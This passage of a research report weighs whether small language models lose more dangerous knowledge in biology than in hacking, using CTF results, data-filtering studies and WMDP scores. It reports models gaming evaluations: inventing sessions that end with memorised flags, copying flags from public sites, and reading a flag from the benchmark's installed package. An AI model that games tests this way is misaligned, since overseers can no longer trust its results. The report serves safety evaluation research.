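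*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes an extreme form of recall that earlier researchers had observed. The model invents a whole session, including the output of its commands, and ends with a memorised flag without interacting with the target.

A remembered method is much harder to detect than a remembered flag. If a model recalls how a challenge works and then carries out the attack, its record looks the same as if it had discovered the flaw itself. Under Milner and colleagues' method, both would count as genuine.

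A higher score with web access on old challenges is poor evidence that the model lacked facts about hacking, because it may have found the answers online. When Lee and colleagues added web search to one harness, its NYU score rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, but the records contained 71 attempts to cheat, mostly by copying flags from public sites. In one run, the model installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it.

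Memorisation probably favours large models, which can store more of the text that appears only rarely in training data. If so, public benchmarks understate the real skill of small models relative to large ones. High-school hacking challenges may be an exception, because popular ones have many write-ups, which even a small model may have memorised.

Rewritten challenges could help show how far models rely on remembered facts. *Capture the Flags* (2026) uses a tool that changes a challenge's code while preserving the exploit. If a large model's score fell more than a small model's on the rewritten versions, memorised solutions would be a likely reason.

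### Removing security text from training

A more direct test of the premise would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with security text and one without. If hacking is mostly general procedural skill, the model trained without security text should do much worse on security exams but keep much of its success on live tasks. If it also failed the live tasks, but succeeded when given reference notes, the likely cause would be missing facts.

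Nobody appears to have published a data-filtering experiment that tests hacking ability. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on weapons-related biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered medical text because its models were too small for a useful test of dangerous abilities.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text from which they had removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Removing tokens was far more effective than removing documents. A model trained on unfiltered text needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the largest token-filtered model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered one.

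This precision would be useful in security, where harmful and ordinary technical text overlap so much. But a filter that removed write-ups would remove examples of procedure along with the facts. An informative experiment would have to filter reference facts and worked solutions separately and use models large enough to complete some live tasks.

### Which tasks depend most on rare facts

The ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence so far, since nobody has measured these tasks on a common scale. It applies to a model with no internet access or reference notes.

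| Task, from least to most dependent | Dependence on rare facts | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging a single function for a common type of flaw | Low | The code is in view and the rules are widely known |
| High-school CTFs | Low | Most techniques are standard, though notes still helped GPT-4 Turbo |
| Privilege escalation through standard misconfigurations | Low, with exceptions | The machine reveals most of what the model needs, but some techniques are specialised |
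| Finding unknown flaws in a whole project | Medium | Some flaws depend on how distant code or a library behaves |
| University and professional CTFs | Medium | Many need an unusual technique as well as a long plan |
| Exploiting memory errors on a particular system | High | Details of the system determine whether the exploit works |
| Recognising a known flaw from a version number | Very high | The target doesn't reveal that the version is vulnerable |

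The middle rows are the least certain, because failures there could equally come from poor planning. The last row is the easiest to change, because a local copy of the vulnerability catalogue would turn most of the task into a search.

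## Whether small models lose more in biology

The argument's third premise is that biological misuse depends more on rare facts than hacking does. If so, a small model should keep less of a large model's biological ability than of its cyber ability. In the best experiment on the premise, researchers removed biology text from the training data. The closest test of the conclusion is a set of exam questions covering both fields.

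### Models trained without dual-use biology

Dual-use biology is knowledge that could help with both medicine and weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without dual-use biology. Each model processed 550 billion tokens.

The team compiled 6,178 technical terms from papers on the unwanted topics. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training text. The weak filter did the same for most of the training. For the last 50 billion tokens, it passed documents with two or more of the terms to a classifier, a small model that judged whether each one was about the unwanted topics, and kept those that weren't.

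The team then tested the models on the biology section of WMDP, the benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They used two formats:

- **Multiple choice.** The model sees the question and four options. The team dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three larger models had all answered them correctly from the options alone.
- **Completion.** The model sees only the question. The team measures how probable the model makes each of the four answers, one at a time, so the model can't compare them.

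| Training text | Multiple choice | Completion | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | |

On completion questions, the model with the strong filter did no better than guessing, although its general ability had hardly changed. It did better on multiple choice, where it kept 58% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing (10.4 / 18.0). Part of that margin probably comes from exam technique. In another experiment, the team trained models on biology papers they had deliberately filled with errors, and the filtered models' scores often went up. The errors couldn't have taught the models correct facts, so the models may have learnt enough biological vocabulary to spot the likelier option.

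The filtered models could also have scored lower because they had seen fewer exam questions in training. To check this, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 general exam questions. Each gained about two points, so the gap remained.

General skill therefore couldn't make up for the missing text. This is good evidence that answering written biology questions depends on stored facts, at least for a model of this size.

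### Trying to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 24,453 biology papers. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. The filtered models resisted this retraining throughout. The knowledge was much easier to restore in models that had learnt the biology and then had it suppressed, and even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression.

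In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia without the biology articles. It then needed 85 million tokens of biology text to match a model trained on those articles from the start. A model whose biology knowledge they had suppressed after training needed only 13 million.

Security training has worked much faster, with fewer than 500 CTF-Dojo records noticeably improving Qwen3-8B. This fits the idea that hacking relies on procedures a small model can learn quickly, while biology exams require it to memorize many separate facts. But the models had very different prior training, since Qwen3-8B had probably already been trained on a lot of security text, while the filtered models had been trained on very little dual-use biology.

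The retraining also restored only a small part of what the filter had removed. The filter took out 8.42% of the about 410 million documents in the main training text, or roughly 34.5 million. In a test that included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents flagged by the term list weren't about the unwanted topics. The filtered models may therefore have lacked much background biology as well as rare facts, which could have made the papers harder to learn from.

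### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

Filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

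So the filter had removed what the models could recall but not their ability to read. Jin and colleagues found the same split by deleting weights, which makes it more convincing. However, an answer that is easy to find in a short passage requires little reasoning, so the test doesn't show whether a small model could combine several papers or notice that one of them doesn't apply.

The team also tried a defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up. This impaired the models' use of the abstracts, but no defence the team tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

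### What a single model size leaves open

*Deep Ignorance* tested the effect of filtering text out of the training data. The filter removed common and rare facts about a topic together, whereas shrinking a model tends to remove the rare ones first. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters, so the results can't show how much knowledge of biology a model would lose if it had, say, 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

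A small model can hold a fair amount of this knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full biology section, and the team had stopped training once it passed 50%. Llama 3.1 8B, which has only slightly more parameters but was trained on far more text, scored 72.4% in the team's tests.

A more informative experiment would train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, along with a matching set of models trained without security text. If larger filtered models worked out many of the missing answers from general biology, the questions would depend less on stored facts than they appear to at 6.9 billion parameters.

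### The dispute over tacit knowledge

An exam can show that a model lacks facts, but the premise is about misuse, and people disagree about what limits misuse. Some think tacit knowledge, the expertise people can't fully write down, matters more than facts, because a person could have every relevant paper and still fail in the lab. Others think tacit knowledge is overrated, because good written advice can replace much of the experience.

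Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) give some support to each side in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They call specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, but argue that language models may be lowering this barrier by helping novices design experiments and troubleshoot failed ones. They cite an earlier result in which a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on written questions about practical laboratory problems.

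Written questions can't show how much hands-on skill matters. OpenAI's specially trained version of GPT-OSS-120b still did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, and even after a correct diagnosis, someone has to do the laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues studied only tasks done on a computer (in silico) and call the effect in a real laboratory an urgent open question.

Li and colleagues answer a related objection, that the main obstacle to biological misuse is getting materials and equipment. They expect automation, outsourcing and amateur laboratories to reduce this obstacle, and point out that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it. They add that knowing about more dangerous agents increases the expected harm even if the obstacle remains. These are reasonable grounds for testing knowledge, but they don't show that biological misuse depends on facts more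 than hacking does.

If hands-on skill is the main limit, the premise could still be true but would matter much less. Suppose a laboratory task succeeds only if the plan is right and the person carries it out properly. With invented figures, a large model gets the plan right 80% of the time and a small one 50%, and a novice can carry out a correct plan 5% of the time:

- Large model: 80% × 5% = 4%
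- Small model: 50% × 5% = 2.5%

The small model still has 63% of the large one's success rate, as it would if the novice never made a mistake, but the difference between the models has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 1.5. Here, we would learn little about the danger from knowing that small models lose more in biology.

If tacit knowledge is overrated, what the model knows matters more, but the premise still depends on what kind of advice is useful. Some problems can be solved only by someone who remembers an obscure detail from a few papers, which would support the premise. Others require reasoning from the results to a likely cause, then choosing the next check. That is a procedural skill, much like debugging a failed exploit, and the more biology relies on it, the less biology differs from hacking. How much each kind of problem matters seems to be the central question, and neither side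 of the dispute resolves it.

### What large models added for novices

Zhang and colleagues measured how much large models help people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They recruited 57 novices and gave them tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with leading models from 2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The others could search the web but not use AI.

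After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. (The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.) The effect varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Web search only | With large models | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
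| Coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not reported |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not reported |

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so novices with models didn't necessarily know more than they did.

The results on the last task support the premise. Everyone received the published paper that the task was based on, and the models gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because people could read the paper instead of searching the literature. If so, much of the help models normally give comes from finding or remembering the right information. But this evidence is weak, because the team accidentally left out a required section of the instructions and some models refused to help.

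Other results suggest that models helped with procedure. The largest gain came on the coding task, where participants had to write working programs. Across the study, responses written with models were 37 percentage points more likely to show that someone had corrected a major error. The team thinks error correction may explain the improvement better than explanations or information gathering, though only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help.

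The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% unaided, while novices using models scored 25%. A person who can't tell good advice from bad doesn't get the full benefit of a model, and a less reliable small model might make that problem worse. The study didn't single out small models, so it doesn't show how much they help novices.

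### One small model in both fields

WMDP allows a direct comparison of biology and cybersecurity because it has four-option questions on both. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, and removed anything too sensitive to publish. The 2024 paper gives scores for Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and GPT-4, all now old models.

| Model | Total parameters | Biology | Cybersecurity |
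| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 7 billion | 65.5% | 42.9% |
| Yi-34B | 34 billion | 76.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 81.6% | 51.8% |

Against GPT-4, Zephyr-7B's retention (its share of GPT-4's margin over guessing) is:

- Biology: (65.5 − 25) / (81.6 − 25) = 40.5 / 56.6 = 72%
- Cybersecurity: (42.9 − 25) / (51.8 − 25) = 17.9 / 26.8 = 67%

The small model keeps slightly more of the biology, contrary to the argument. Against Yi-34B, the order reverses:

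- Biology: (65.5 − 25) / (76.3 − 25) = 40.5 / 51.3 = 79%
- Cybersecurity: (42.9 − 25) / (45.8 − 25) = 17.9 / 20.8 = 86%

Neither difference is reliable. The difference is 5 percentage points in the comparison with GPT-4 and 7 in the one with Yi-34B, but the margins of error are about 10 and 14 points if we treat the scores as independent samples.

Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences in training. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, ran WMDP on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion. They counted the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so a refusal couldn't lower the score. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest models appear to keep a smaller share of the largest model's score in cybersecurity than in biology. This also counts against the conclusion that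 small models lose more in biology, at least for exam knowledge.

### Newer models

Recent scores are easier to find for biology. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 86.3% for GPT-OSS-120b and 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, another large downloadable model, on the same 1,273 biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used for small models. Against GPT-OSS-120b, retention is:

- Llama 3.1 8B: (72.4 − 25) / (86.3 − 25) = 47.4 / 61.3 = 77%
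- Gemma 3 4B: (63.9 − 25) / (86.3 − 25) = 38.9 / 61.3 = 63%

These figures may be a little low for the small models, because GPT-OSS-120b ran at its high reasoning setting and the small ones probably answered directly.

Neither source gives matching cybersecurity scores from WMDP. The nearest substitute is CyberMetric, the general security exam on which Qwen3-4B keeps 92% of GPT-OSS-120b's margin over guessing. Gemma 3 4B's figure in biology is 63%, but this gap may not mean that small models lose more there. CyberMetric mostly tests common facts, which small models retain well in any field, while WMDP's biology section covers specialised research, and that difference could explain the whole gap.

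A developer's safety report could compare the two fields more fairly by testing a small and a large model from the same family on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* covers both fields, but it uses WMDP for biology and chemistry and CTFs for cybersecurity. The models it compares on WMDP also all have well over ten billion parameters.

### Why exam scores can't settle it

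The biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP are both written exams, but they test different mixtures of skills. In the 2024 version, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions (49%) involve reviewing low-level code, reviewing a function or taking apart network data, and these questions supply much of the relevant material. The biology questions mainly test knowledge. If small models were good at using information supplied in the question, Zephyr-7B should have lost clearly less in cybersecurity than in biology, and it didn't. But reading low-level code is hard, and small models lose the ability to carry out hard procedures as well as knowledge of obscure facts.

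Li and colleagues say that a low score on WMDP suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. They also checked that the biology questions are a fair guide to more sensitive knowledge. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored about as well on 122 questions that the team had held back as too hazardous. This supports WMDP as a test of knowledge, which is only part of what hacking or laboratory work requires.

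The large models' scores also differ greatly between the two fields. GPT-4 scored 56.6 points above guessing in biology but only 26.8 in cybersecurity. One extra point for a small model therefore adds 1.8 points of retention in biology and 3.7 in cybersecurity. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) likewise reports that nearly every model it tested did better on the biology questions than on the cybersecurity ones.

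Comparison with a stronger large model would therefore lower retention more in cybersecurity than in biology. If the large model scored 70% in cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B's retention there would fall from 67% to 40% (17.9 / 45). In biology, its retention would still be 66% against Llama 4 Maverick's score of 86.4%.

The guessing score matters just as much. Starting from the 46% that always choosing the longest answer earns in biology, Zephyr-7B's retention against GPT-4 becomes:

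- (65.5 − 46) / (81.6 − 46) = 19.5 / 35.6 = 55%

This is below the 67% for cybersecurity, so the argument now looks right. The calculation is only approximate, because the 46% comes from the later version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, which has 3,668 questions, while Zephyr's scores come from an earlier version with 4,157. The cybersecurity questions may also have a similar shortcut, and correcting for it would lower the 67% too.

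Comparing small and large models on practical tasks would matter most, but biology has no close equivalent of a live hacking test. A model can attempt a CTF alone, while a laboratory experiment needs a person, who may cause it to fail. Coding tasks like those in the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark come closest, because a model can attempt them on its own and a program can check the result, but they cover only computational biology. Running small and large models on them would at least test multi-step work, where small models have lost most in cybersecurity, instead of quiz answers.

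### What web search would change

Web search should help most where a missing fact is the only obstacle. The *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that it could restore much of a small model's score on biology questions if it finds the right passage. The test in that paper gave the model the abstract, so the model did not have to search for it. In real use, the model has to choose search terms, and a model that has never read about a topic may not know which ones to use.

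Human novices had the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues' participants scored only 5% on the virology test with web search but no AI. When they received the right paper on the Long-Form Virology task, they did as well as people using large models. This suggests that a small model with good search could provide much of the help on tasks where the hard part is finding the right document. The low scores show that many people wouldn't get far with a search engine alone, though O'Brien and colleagues are right that a person can use one without a model.

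Search seems to help less often in hacking than in biology, since GPT-OSS-120b rarely found anything useful by browsing during capture-the-flag challenges. The main exception is recognising a known flaw from a software version number.

The invented scores from earlier in the report show how search could affect retention. Suppose search raises the small model's biology score from 55% to 80% and the large model's from 85% to 90%, but adds only two points to each model's CTF score.

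| Test | Large model | Small model | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology questions, no search | 85% | 55% | 30 / 60 = 50% |
| Biology questions, with search | 90% | 80% | 55 / 65 = 85% |
| CTF challenges, no search | 60% | 12% | 12 / 60 = 20% |
| CTF challenges, with search | 62% | 14% | 14 / 62 = 23% |

If small models mainly lack facts in biology, search should close much of their gap with larger models there but hardly change the gap in hacking. Any advantage small models have in cybersecurity relative to biology would then be largest offline, though an attacker could still narrow the biology gap by storing papers on the laptop that runs the model.

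Researchers could test this premise by giving small and large models from one family the same search tool in biology and hacking, then measuring how much each score rises. If the small model's score rose a lot in biology but little in hacking, that would support the idea that missing facts hold it back more in biology. If its biology score barely rose even when the search found the right papers, the small model would have to be failing at something other than recall.
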